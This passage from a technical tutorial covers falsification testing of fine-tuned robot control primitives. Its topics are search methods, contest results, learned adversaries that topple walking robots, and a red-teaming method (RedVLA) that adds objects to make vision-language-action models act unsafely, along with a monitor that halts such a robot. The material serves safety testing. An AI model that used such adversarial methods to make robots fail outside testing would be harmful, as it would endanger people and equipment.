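
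### Using the reference primitive as a guide

The engineer can also compare a tuned primitive with the reference primitive. Computing their actions in a state takes no simulation, so a computer can compare them in millions of states and start the search where they differ most.

In the braking example, the two primitives brake identically up to 1.5 m/s and differ by 0.5 m/s² above that. Sampling only states above 1.5 m/s raises the share of violations from 0.37% to 1.6%. Most of these states still satisfy the constraint, so a large difference is not sufficient for a violation. At 2 m/s, for example, the primitives differ as much with an obstacle 4 m ahead as with one 1.1 m ahead, yet at 4 m the tuned primitive stops with 2.85 m to spare. Because the difference is the same at every distance, it cannot guide the search any further, and the engineer has to use the margin instead.

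A large difference between the primitives is not necessary for a violation either. Suppose that the tuned primitive braked at 1.98 m/s² instead of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both. The divergence would be only 0.02 nats, but a robot moving at 2 m/s with 1.0 m left to stop would overshoot by 1 cm. Near the edge of the recoverable set, almost any loss of braking causes a violation. If the two primitives share a fault, both may violate the constraint without differing at all.

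The two primitives may act alike when the robot starts at rest and differ only after the planner has commanded it to speed up and then stop. The engineer should therefore compare them along whole runs, not only at the start state, and keep some trials for states where they agree. The engineer should also rank the differences in physical units rather than nats, because values in nats depend on the reference's standard deviation.

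Another option is to make every trial a paired test and search for the tuned primitive's lowest margin among trials that the reference passes, so the engineer doesn't have to compute the recoverable states first. For the braking robot, this search finds the same corner, at 2 m/s and 1.0 m, but takes twice as many simulations.

### The 2026 falsification contest

ARCH-COMP, an annual contest for verification software, has a falsification category in which tools search simulated systems for violations of requirements. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest edition, which had eight tools. Each tool tried to violate each requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The teams ran the tools on their own computers and submitted the inputs they found, which the organisers replayed where their checking software allowed it.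 Teams could choose their own input format in one track, while the other required all inputs to change in steps at fixed times.

Two of the systems are the most similar to a learned primitive because their controllers are neural networks. In one, the network holds a magnet above a coil at a commanded position. If the magnet is off by more than about 3% of that position, it must return to within that tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second. Another version widens the tolerance to about 4%, which makes violations harder for the tools to find. In the other system, a recurrent network controls a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run.

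The table compares uniform random sampling with three tools in the fixed-format track. ForeSee combines a tree search over the parts of the rule with numerical optimization. ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimization, and GLLMPro gets its inputs from the language model GPT-5. Each cell gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and the average number of simulations they took.

| Requirement | Random sampling | ForeSee | ConBO-LS | GLLMPro |
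|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below 120 mph for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (1) |
| Magnet settles, 3% tolerance | 10 (277) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | 10 (158) |
| Magnet settles, 4% tolerance | No result | 5 (809) | 0 | 10 (170) |
| Pacemaker keeps its pulse count within limits | 6 (576) | 0 | 10 (201) | 10 (5) |
| Cars in a line of five keep their gaps (fifth rule) | 10 (37) | 10 (52) | 10 (32) | 7 (251) |

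The speed limit resembles the braking example because its violations lie in a corner of the search space. In the simulations by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, constant full throttle took the car to only 120.2 mph within 20 seconds. Random sampling found no violations in 15,000 simulations, while the language model found one on its first try every time. Violations of the five-car rule are common, and random sampling did better than the language model at finding them.

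ConBO-LS was at a disadvantage because it had to split each budget of 1,500 simulations across all of a system's requirements. Other tools had help, such as ATheNA, whose team studied each model's internals and wrote hints for the search by hand. The organisers did not name a winner.

The input format also strongly affected whether random sampling found a violation. One rule requires the car to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the free-format track, random sampling found a violation of this rule in only one of ten attempts, after 923 simulations. In the fixed-format track, it found one in every attempt, after about 20 simulations. A tester who allows only one input format could easily conclude, wrongly, that a primitive has no fault.

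Replaying the submitted inputs exposed some false alarms. The tool FalCAuN reported violations of one of the five-car rules in all ten attempts, but the organisers could not confirm them. FalCAuN checks rules only at separate moments and can miss what happens in between.

Two requirements withstood every tool that tried them in 2026: the steam condenser's pressure limits and one rule for an artificial benchmark.

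### Language models, diffusion models and learned dynamics

LLM-Falsifier, a method by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model to propose one trial at a time. The prompt contains the rule, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten trials. Each trial is listed with its margin, the system's outputs at several times, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the margin. Using GPT-5 mini and at most 100 simulations, the method came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 contest results. On six of them, it found a violation with its first simulation in all ten attempts.

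Much of this success comes from the inputs' descriptive names. When the prompt listed only numbered inputs and margins, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt also gave the rule and called the inputs "throttle" and "brake", the model always succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average.

LLM-Falsifier did poorly where names were less helpful. It violated the magnet rule in one of ten attempts, after 97 simulations, while random sampling violated it in every attempt, after about 39. It never violated two of the four gear-shifting rules. Gears are whole numbers, so many different inputs give exactly the same margin, which then doesn't show whether a new input is closer to a violation. Each trial also took about 82 seconds on the car benchmark.

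A language model would probably suggest testing the braking robot at top speed and the shortest recoverable distance straight away. But fine-tuning can leave faults that physical common sense does not predict. If the primitive braked softly only between 0.7 and 0.8 m/s, the language model could not infer this from the names of the inputs.

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples. It learns from simulated runs to generate pairs of inputs *x* and the system's responses *y*. A second network, *S*, learns to predict how close each pair is to a violation. The search then samples from a tilted distribution:

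$$p_\beta(x,y) \propto p(x,y)\,e^{\beta S(x,y)}$$

Here *p* is the diffusion model's original distribution, and a larger β shifts more of the samples towards likely violations. For the braking robot, tilting uniform sampling with *S* set to the negative of the true margin in metres would raise the share of violating states from 0.37% to about 23% at a β of 10, and to about 98% at a β of 50. In practice, the search has to learn *S* as it runs. Khandait, Biswas and their co-authors proved that tilting makes violations more frequent if violating runs tend to get higher scores than safe ones. Flat margins remove that ordering, and DiffTilt failed on the same two gear rules as LLM-Falsifier. It also failed on the speed limit.

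DiffTilt did better on some long and complicated rules. It needed between 10 and 18 simulations on average, depending on its settings, to find a violation of the rule that all five cars in the line keep their distance. FReaK, a surrogate-based tool that did very well in the 2025 contest, needed 110.5. But DiffTilt's count leaves out the 4,000 examples used to train its diffusion model, which is nearly 700 per rule when divided among the six five-car rules that share the model.

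In a second test, the "violation" to be found was a successful manoeuvre by a tractor with a trailer. In each of six settings, DiffTilt found one in all ten attempts, taking between 20 and 56 simulations on average. FReaK succeeded every time in two of the settings but only once in ten attempts in two others. However, DiffTilt's search used a cost function that reflected progress towards the goal throughout the run, while FReaK could use only the formal rule. Some of DiffTilt's advantage may therefore come from its more informative cost function, which an engineer could also give to other searches.

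For the magnet system, Kötz and colleagues' method, FalConN, first trains a neural network on a single run to predict how the magnet moves. It converts the network into a compact formula, then uses gradients to find the command sequence with the lowest predicted margin. If the real system still satisfies the rule under those commands, FalConN adds the run to the training data and repeats the process. It found violations of the 3% rule after 3.0 runs on average and of the 4% rule after 2.4, succeeding in all ten attempts on both. On a third magnet rule, it succeeded in six attempts, after 4.8 runs on average.

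These figures are not directly comparable with the contest's, because the contest's free-format track requires jumps in the magnet's commanded position to be at least three seconds apart, whereas FalConN's commands could jump every 0.2 seconds. Its violations of the first two rules came from changing the command so often that the magnet never had time to settle. Whether these violations count as faults depends on whether a real planner could send such commands, and so whether the operating set should include them.

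### Coverage and failed searches

When a search finds no state that violates the constraint, engineers often report coverage, a measure of how thoroughly the trials filled the space. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no trial. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, across all box-shaped regions, between the share of trials that fell inside a region and that region's share of the total volume. Subtracting the star discrepancy from 1 gives a coverage score.

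Trials with a high coverage score can still miss a small set of failing states. For the braking robot, these states make up 0.37% of the recoverable area, so a large, evenly spread set of trials could have a star-discrepancy coverage above 99% without including any of them.

Dispersion can guarantee that a search finds a fault only if the engineer knows how large the fault would be. The largest circle that fits inside the braking robot's failing region has a radius of about 0.04, again counting metres and metres per second alike. If every circle of that size contains a trial, at least one trial must have landed in the region. A grid of about 2,700 points would be fine enough to ensure this, but with ten inputs and 33 values for each, a grid would need about 1.5 quadrillion points. Nobody knows the size of the fault before the search, and to rule out faults small enough to fit between trials,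 the engineer needs a limit on how quickly the margin can change from one trial to the next.

If a robot cannot reach much of the state space, state coverage stays low however long the test runs. Corso and colleagues report a stopping rule based on growth, the amount of coverage each new trial adds. Growth also slows when the search method is stuck, so low growth does not show that the trials have covered every reachable state.

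Other measures are based on activity inside the neural network, such as which neurons the tests have activated. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on this approach. The approach assumes that tests are more likely to reveal errors when they exercise more of a network's behaviour, but the review lists the relation between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. For example, a primitive can activate the same neurons to different degrees in a slow stop and a fast stop, and only one of the stops may end in a collision.

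The steam condenser shows that a failed search is weak evidence that a constraint holds. In 2026, neither the contest tools nor LLM-Falsifier found a violation of its pressure limits. Yet the 2025 results that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues reproduce show that FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, had found one in all ten attempts, after 45.1 simulations on average. Other methods ran thousands of simulations without finding any.

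Statistical bounds can fail in the same way. Part-X, another tool in the contest, estimates what share of the input space violates a rule and gives 95% confidence bounds. For one five-car rule, it found no violation and put the upper bound at zero. Two other tools found violations of that rule in eight of ten attempts, one of them after about 44 simulations on average. For two further rules in the fixed-format track, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found violations in all ten attempts. Its bounds depend on Gaussian-process estimates of the margin, which can miss narrow regions where the rule is violated.

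An engineer can test a search by planting a fault. For a braking primitive, the engineer might make a copy that brakes too softly in a narrow range of speeds, then run the search on the copy twenty times. If the search finds the planted fault only twice, it would probably miss a real one of the same size. If it finds the fault every time, it can detect faults of that kind, but it might still miss a narrower one or one that appears only after an unusual series of commands.

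## Adversaries that act through commands, sensor errors and pushes

Most of the searches described so far set every command and disturbance before a run starts. A learned adversary instead picks each one during the run, after observing the robot's state and how it responded to the previous one.

Training an adversary turns testing into a second reinforcement-learning problem. The engineer freezes the tuned primitive, and both it and the simulator become part of the adversary's environment. The adversary acts through commands, sensor errors or pushes, and it earns a high reward when the primitive violates the constraint. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, point out that this approach suits long runs because it produces one policy instead of a separate input for every time step. However, training is laborious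 and must start again for each system under test.

Suppose the braking robot starts at rest, 5 m from the obstacle. To expose the fault, the adversary has to command 2 m/s and then order a stop when the obstacle is between 1.146 m and 1.0 m away. The robot crosses that window in 0.073 seconds. A fixed schedule of commands has to order the stop within that time, and a change in the floor's grip would make it miss the window. An adversary that observes the distance can adjust its timing. If it makes ten decisions per second, the robot moves 20 cm between decisions and could cross the window between two of them, but the adversary can learn to slow the robot slightly beforehand so that one decision falls inside.

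### A reward for likely failures

The adversary's reward determines which failures it looks for. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, wanted the most likely failure, because in many settings some failure is always possible. Another car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, for example, and no driver could avoid it. Their adversary picks a disturbance *x* at each step and receives

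$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

R_E is a bonus for a failure, *d* is the distance by which a run missed failure, and p(x|s) is the estimated probability of disturbance x in state s. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among failing runs, the most probable one earns the adversary the highest reward.

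Suppose one failure needs two unusual disturbances, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The log-probabilities total −6.9 for the first failure and −9.2 for the second, so the adversary chooses the first, which is ten times as likely. The bonus R_E must also be above about 6.9 for the adversary to choose that failure over an uneventful run that stops 5 cm from the obstacle, which earns −0.05.

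Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists tree search, deep reinforcement learning and the exploration method go-explore among the algorithms researchers have used to train or run such adversaries.

For a primitive, the probability term makes sense for pushes and sensor errors, but less so for commands. If p(x|s) reflects how often the current planner sends each command, the reward steers the adversary away from commands that this planner rarely sends, even though a new planner may send them often. The engineer can instead give every allowed command the same probability and keep realistic probabilities for pushes and sensor errors.

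Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which looks for failures that occur in a new system but not in an older one. It runs two simulators in parallel with the same disturbances and rewards the adversary when their outcomes differ. They used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. For a tuned primitive, the older system is the reference primitive, so this is a paired test in which the adversary learns which disturbances make the two primitives' outcomes differ.

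### The planner's commands as the attack channel

When the primitive is under test, the natural choice is to let the adversary control the planner's commands. The constraint has to hold for every command the interface accepts, so the interface sets the adversary's limits, and nobody has to decide how strong a push is realistic. Commands are also easy to replay on a real robot, since they are only numbers sent to the controller.

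An adversary that works through commands also has to bring the robot into a bad state by a route the robot can take. A simulator reset can put the robot into a state it could never reach, but a failure the adversary produces from an ordinary start is reachable, at least in the simulator.

The adversary needs one restriction, because otherwise it can cause violations that don't expose a fault in the primitive. It could order the braking robot to drive at 2 m/s and never order a stop, and the robot would hit the obstacle however well the primitive brakes. The engineer can require a stop order while the state is still recoverable, or use the differential reward, which is zero for a collision that the reference primitive also has. Müller and colleagues imposed a similar rule in their tests of ship controllers, where the other ship, which the search controls, has to obey the traffic rules so that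 any violation is the fault of the controller under test.

The adversary should also send commands no faster than a planner could. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier ship adversaries that changed a vessel's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, which produced jerky, implausible courses. The paper's own adversary picks a waypoint and can pick another only after the ship reaches it. Each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination.

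Changing a walking robot's commands can be enough to make it fail. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot tried to walk forward at 0.5 m/s while its velocity commands changed at random. With the strongest changes, a controller trained without an adversary succeeded in 12% of attempts, and one trained with an adversary succeeded in 73%.

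### A walking robot that withstood standard push tests

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of a learned adversary. The adversary attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler controller is a small neural network that receives no information about the terrain. In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s under this controller while the adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

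The learned adversary was compared with four standard push tests within the same force limits: a constant push of random strength, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. The learned adversary caused a fall every time, while none of the four tests caused one in 1,000 trials.

The adversary's pushes were no stronger than those in the standard tests, but it could change them at every control step in response to the robot's posture and joint speeds. A thousand trials without a fall show that random pushes of that kind rarely topple the robot, but a well-timed series still might.

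People also had trouble finding the weakness. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The volunteers could push it with up to 100 newtons and change its sideways speed and turning rate, and each had five minutes after learning the controls. Only three succeeded, taking 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary that could act only five times a second and had no joint readings took 1.38 seconds. The adversary had the advantage of long training, but an engineer who tests a primitive by hand for an afternoon is in much the same position as the volunteers.

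The second controller was much harder to topple. A team had used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves, and it rarely fell in practice. Shi and colleagues gave the adversary three channels:

| Channel | Limit |
|---|---|
| Velocity commands | 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways, 0.5 rad/s turning |
| Error in the estimated orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw |
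| Pushes on the feet | 15 newtons |

No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second control step. The adversary could not make the robot fall using any single channel, but it could using any two or all three. The controller would therefore have passed every test that attacked one channel at a time. Attacks on a primitive should include commands, but combine them with other channels.

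The adversary also used commands to prepare an attack. On stairs, it first turned the robot to face a vulnerable direction near the edge and then made it fall, whereas on flat ground it attacked immediately. A planner could accidentally put a robot in the same position.

Shi and colleagues also tested the real robot, using only commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the pushes accurately. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, though they stopped the real one before it hit the ground. When they scaled the errors down to at most 2°, it stayed up in both.

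Errors of 3° are plausible, because motion capture showed that the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3° while it walked on flat indoor ground. The 2° result is less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from scaling down an existing attack. An adversary trained from the start with a limit of 2° might have found a different sequence that worked.

In simulation, the same method also toppled a different four-legged robot, whose controller plans its movements with an explicit physical model, so neural networks are not the only controllers with such weaknesses.

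### Why negating the controller's reward failed

A common way to train an adversary is to give it the controller's reward with the sign reversed, so the two play a zero-sum game. When Shi and colleagues trained an adversary this way, the robot never fell.

The controller's reward mostly measured how well the robot walked, such as how closely it followed the commanded speed and how little torque it used. Bad walking produced penalties, while a fall produced a reward of zero. The adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's, so it was higher when the robot kept walking badly than when it fell. The adversary therefore learned to make the robot walk badly.

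Their own reward for the adversary is based on the failure itself:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\right]$$

The first term subtracts one point from the adversary's score for every step in which the robot has not failed. The second adds smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and pushing the joint torques over their limits. These rewards guide the adversary before it has caused its first fall. A penalty on the adversary's network weights keeps its output smooth. Without this penalty, the attack flipped between its extreme values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

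They then removed parts of the reward one at a time:

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Controller's reward, sign reversed | 320 | No |
| No cost for a robot that has not failed | 280 | No |
| Nothing for tilting and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Nothing for excess torque | 720 | Yes |

Two of the five adversaries converged on a strategy that never made the robot fall, although the other three did. So when an adversary finds no failures, the reason may be its reward rather than the strength of the primitive. Planting a known fault, as described for other searches, is a useful way to check.

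For a hard constraint, the constraint margin is a natural starting point for the adversary's reward. The primitive's training reward is a poor substitute because the planner's task probably dominates it. For example, if a braking primitive is rewarded for smooth stops, a zero-sum adversary would try to provoke jerky ones, even if they don't violate the constraint.

### Attack, retrain and attack again

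Once an adversary has found a failure, the engineer can add its attacks to the training data and retrain the primitive. The retrained primitive is a new controller, so it needs to be tested with a new attack.

Shi and colleagues showed why with their simple controller. Their first adversary could push the robot towards only one side, and it made the robot fall. They retrained the controller against those pushes, then trained a second adversary that could push towards either side. The robot fell again, mostly because of pushes in the direction the first adversary could not use.

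In a related experiment, they left the adversary unrestricted from the start but made the controller weak against sideways pushes. During its original training, they applied random forces only within 45° of straight ahead or straight behind. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes better, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to rightward ones. The robot resisted both only after a second round of retraining. The first adversary could presumably have pushed in either direction, but its attacks revealed only one of the two weaknesses.

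The competition controller needed only one round of further training. Shi and colleagues started from its existing weights and, in 5% of cases, replaced the usual random disturbances with the adversary's attacks. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. These results are good evidence that the controller improved, but a newly trained adversary's failure to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists.

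Retraining an anchored primitive on attacks raises the KL penalty in the same way as a planner that visits the dangerous state more often. Suppose an adversary controls 5% of training runs, each 50 steps long, and brings the robot into the dangerous state for one step in each run it controls. The state then makes up 0.1% of all steps instead of 0.001%, and its KL divergence of 10 nats uses up the entire budget of 0.01. The anchor pulls the primitive in the right direction if the reference primitive brakes correctly in that state, but it resists the repair if the reference has the same fault.

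Retraining can also damage other behaviour that depends on the same weights, so the engineer should repeat all the earlier tests, not only the attacks that prompted the repair. Replaying only those attacks can overstate the improvement, as a driving study shows. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, used a diffusion model to generate dangerous traffic, then trained a rule-based driving policy on the collisions. On the scenes used for tuning, the failure rate fell by 100% under mild attacks and by 43% under stronger ones. On scenes not used for training, it fell by only 30% to 37.5%.

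Adversaries don't always need to be trained from scratch. Sitorus and colleagues report that they could make a trained adversary effective against another version of the collision-avoidance system. Starting from the old adversary saves computation, but the new one may then repeat the same kind of attack, so at least one adversary should start from random weights.

### What retraining costs in ordinary use

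Shi and colleagues found almost no loss of ordinary performance. On four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by at most 0.008 m/s, and in one case it fell. But they warn that using attacks in a large share of the training runs can make a controller too cautious.

Müller and colleagues found a much larger cost. Their controller steers a ship that has to give way to another ship under the international rules for preventing collisions at sea. In every training iteration, a search looks for 16 new encounters in which the current controller breaks a rule, using up to 320 simulations for each. The results go into a pool of 1,024 encounters, from which all training runs come. They tried three search algorithms, with similar results:

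| | Trained on random encounters | Trained on the searched encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rules in random encounters | 78% | 89–90% |
| Reaches its goal in random encounters | 75% | 44–47% |
| Obeys the rules in searched encounters | 36% | 72–73% |

The compliance figures count only encounters in which a rule applied. When all random encounters are counted, every controller scored above 95%, which hides most of the difference between them. The retrained controllers made wider evasive manoeuvres and often did not reach their goals. Müller and colleagues had also tuned the training settings for the controller trained on random encounters, which may have put the others at a disadvantage. Even after 20 million training steps, the retrained controllers did not meet the standard of a hard constraint, because they broke the rules in about one in ten of the random encounters where a rule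 applied.

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of attack timing. Their adversary distorts a humanoid robot's sensor readings and actions. It decides at each step whether to attack, and each attack incurs a penalty λ. The adversary rarely attacked on flat ground, but a few attacks as the robot moved onto stairs made the robot fall.

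When the adversary instead attacked at every step, the robot learned to be cautious all the time, and without disturbances it performed worse than a robot trained with ordinary random disturbances. Training with selective attacks led to a smaller loss of performance as the disturbances grew stronger. The penalty for attacking had to be moderate, since a high value made attacks so rare that the robot learned little from them.

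In simulation, the robot trained with random disturbances completed 94.4% of its tasks under such disturbances and none under the selective adversary. The robot trained against the adversary completed 95.7% under attack. Adversarial training also helped on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, in 20 attempts on each of five surfaces. The success rate rose from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes, and total successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100.

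These results suggest that retraining reduces performance less when attacks are a small part of training or are limited to vulnerable moments, but the tasks differ too much to prove it. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that the performance of four-legged robots first dropped under attack and then gradually recovered during retraining, so an early measurement can overstate the loss.

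### Red teaming robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to test their physical safety by red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The method leaves the instruction unchanged and adds one object to the scene, such as a knife or a cup. Unlike the adversaries above, it acts only between runs.

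The method has two stages. It first records the robot arm doing the task normally and identifies the places where the arm travels, where it grasps, and where it moves back and forth. It puts the object in one of these places and checks that the task is still possible. In the second stage, it runs the model and moves the object towards the point where the gripper came closest to it, or towards the nearest point where the gripper closed:

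$$p_{k+1} = p_k + \alpha\,\frac{x^* - p_k}{\lVert x^* - p_k\rVert}$$

Here p_k is the object's position after *k* rounds, x* is the chosen point on the gripper's path, and α is the step length, usually 1 cm. If the new position is physically impossible, the method halves the step. It repeats the update until the unsafe behaviour occurs, for up to ten rounds.

Zhang, Zhang and their co-authors tested six models in simulation. The average share of attempts that caused the targeted unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Single-event violations, such as a collision, were the easiest to cause, at over 95% on average. Violations that require one event to follow another were the hardest, at 66.1%. In most of the unsafe runs, the model was still functioning and the robot was working on its task.

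Models that completed more ordinary tasks were often easier to attack. A robot that reliably moves to its target is also more likely to run into an object placed in its way. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks and had a 90.5% rate of unsafe behaviour, compared with 76.5% and 64.9% for the original OpenVLA.

Attacks also transferred between models. The scenes from the first stage alone caused unsafe behaviour in 39% to 57% of single attempts, depending on the model. Adjusting a scene against one model raised the rate on other models by about ten percentage points on average. Engineers could similarly use one primitive's failures as starting points for testing another.

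The violations behind these high rates are of unknown origin, in the terms used for primitives, and attributing them to fine-tuning would require a paired test. The models may never have had a safe behaviour to lose, because the instructions did not mention the added objects and the test has no reference policy known to avoid them. The second stage also assumes that a safe solution remains after the object has moved, without finding one.

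The same study used the unsafe runs to train a monitor that reads the internal activity of the model π0 and halts the robot when the risk seems high. On familiar tasks, the monitor cut the rate of unsafe behaviour from 90.9% to 31.4% and lowered ordinary success by about four percentage points. On unfamiliar tasks, the unsafe rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%, and ordinary success fell by ten points. A monitor of this kind reduces violations but leaves far too many to satisfy a hard constraint.

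### Adversaries that settle on one failure

A trained adversary usually repeats a single strategy, as Shi and colleagues observed. Once it can reliably cause a failure, it gains little reward from trying other strategies. The reward used by Lee and colleagues has the same effect, since after the first failure the adversary only tries to make that failure more probable.

Suppose the braking primitive had a second fault and also braked at only 1.5 m/s² between 0.7 and 0.8 m/s. Starting at 0.8 m/s from the shortest recoverable distance, it would overshoot by about 1.3 cm. At 2 m/s, the original fault alone causes an overshoot of 14.6 cm. An adversary that is rewarded more for a lower margin would always choose the higher speed, so the engineer would not learn about the fault at the lower speed.

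Training several adversaries from different random starting weights may produce different strategies, but the engineer can't control which ones. Shi and colleagues got more predictable variety by changing how much each term counted in the reward. One adversary made the robot fall, another made its body hit a front leg, and a third drove a knee motor over its torque limit. For the braking robot, the engineer could leave the primitive unchanged, cap the commanded speed at 1.5 m/s so that the adversary can't trigger the known fault, and train the adversary again.

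A high failure rate can mean that the adversary is poorly restricted, since some adversaries find failures that are of little use. When Guo, Liu and their co-authors ran their collision-seeking traffic generator without a plausibility check, 88% of its scenes ended in a collision, with an average impact speed of 17 m/s. Adding the check lowered the collision rate to 51% and the average impact speed to 2.1 m/s, and fewer vehicles left the road.

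An adversary that is restricted too tightly can miss failures. In the ship test that Sitorus and colleagues extended, the adversary originally controlled one other vessel and caused near-collisions but no collision. In the new version it controls two, because the simple avoidance system under test can respond to only one threat at a time.

### Simulators and real robots

An adversary learns to exploit anything that causes a failure in the simulator, including the simulator's own errors. For example, if simulated feet slip more easily than real ones, the adversary may learn to use the slipping to cause a failure that will not occur on the real robot. A stronger adversary is more likely to find such errors.

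An adversary in a simulator also cannot find failures that occur only on the real robot. Suppose the real brakes respond 0.05 seconds late and the simulator omits this delay. At 2 m/s, the robot travels another 10 cm in that time. From 1.2 m away, the tuned primitive stops 5.4 cm short of the obstacle in the simulator but hits it in reality. The reference primitive still stops 10 cm short in reality.

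Engineers should therefore replay the failures, and some of the runs that the primitive narrowly survived, on the real robot where this is safe. Replaying commands and false sensor readings needs no extra equipment. Pushes are harder to reproduce, so Shi and colleagues tested them only in simulation. They ran their other attacks on the real robot, but only on flat ground to protect it. RedVLA repeated its test on two real robot arms by placing a knife on the target object and cups in the arm's path. Both arms had completed more than 90% of the ordinary tasks, but with the added objects they behaved unsafely in over 80% of attempts, with ten attempts per task.

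## Estimating how often a rare violation occurs

A search or a trained adversary can find a violation but does not show how often it would occur in use. Although any rate above zero breaks a hard constraint, engineers still need the rate to decide which fault to repair first, to compare two versions of a primitive, and to judge how much evidence a long series of clean runs provides.

The operating set only lists which starts, commands and disturbances are possible. To estimate a rate, the engineer also needs an operating model, which assigns a probability to each one.

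### Counting violations

The simplest estimate comes from drawing *n* independent runs from the operating model and counting those with a negative margin. If each run has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) calls this approximation the Rule of Three and describes it as very accurate for large *n*. After 1,000 clean runs, the violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Supporting a bound of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs, which would take a real robot about 208 days at one run per minute. A single violation in *n* runs raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. The engineer also has to start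 counting again whenever fine-tuning changes the weights.

Estimating a rate takes more runs than bounding it. If violations occur with probability p, the relative standard error of their count over n runs is about 1/√(np), so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 violations. At a probability of 0.00001, that means ten million runs, and about one estimate in three would still be off by more than 10%. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) gives a cautious formula for the number of runs that keeps the error within 10% with 95% confidence. At the same probability, the formula gives 200 million runs, while a normal approximation gives about 38 million. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that a near mid-air collision with a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters to estimate reliably.

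In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial truck planner in simulations where a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. The truck never collided in 2,000 ordinary runs, which bounds the collision rate at 0.15% but does not rule out collisions. Adaptive stress testing then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a method that generates noise with a diffusion model caused nine collisions in 300 runs. Both methods favour noise that leads to collisions, so an engineer has to correct for that bias before using their results to estimate a collision rate in traffic.

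### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes this correction. The engineer draws runs from a proposal, a distribution *q* that produces more violations than the operating model *p*, and weights each run by how much more or less likely it is under the operating model:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(\tau_i)\,\mathbb{1}[\rho(\tau_i)<0], \qquad w(\tau)=\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

Here τ is a run, ρ is its margin, and the indicator is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average if the proposal can produce every violating run that the operating model can.

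For the braking robot, suppose that one run in 100,000 contains a stop from a state where the tuned primitive hits the obstacle. The engineer knows these states and draws half of 1,000 test runs from them. Each of those runs is 50,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so its weight is 0.00002. About 500 runs violate the constraint, and the estimate is 500 × 0.00002 / 1,000 = 0.00001. Its relative standard error is about 3%. Plain counting would need 100 million runs to match that.

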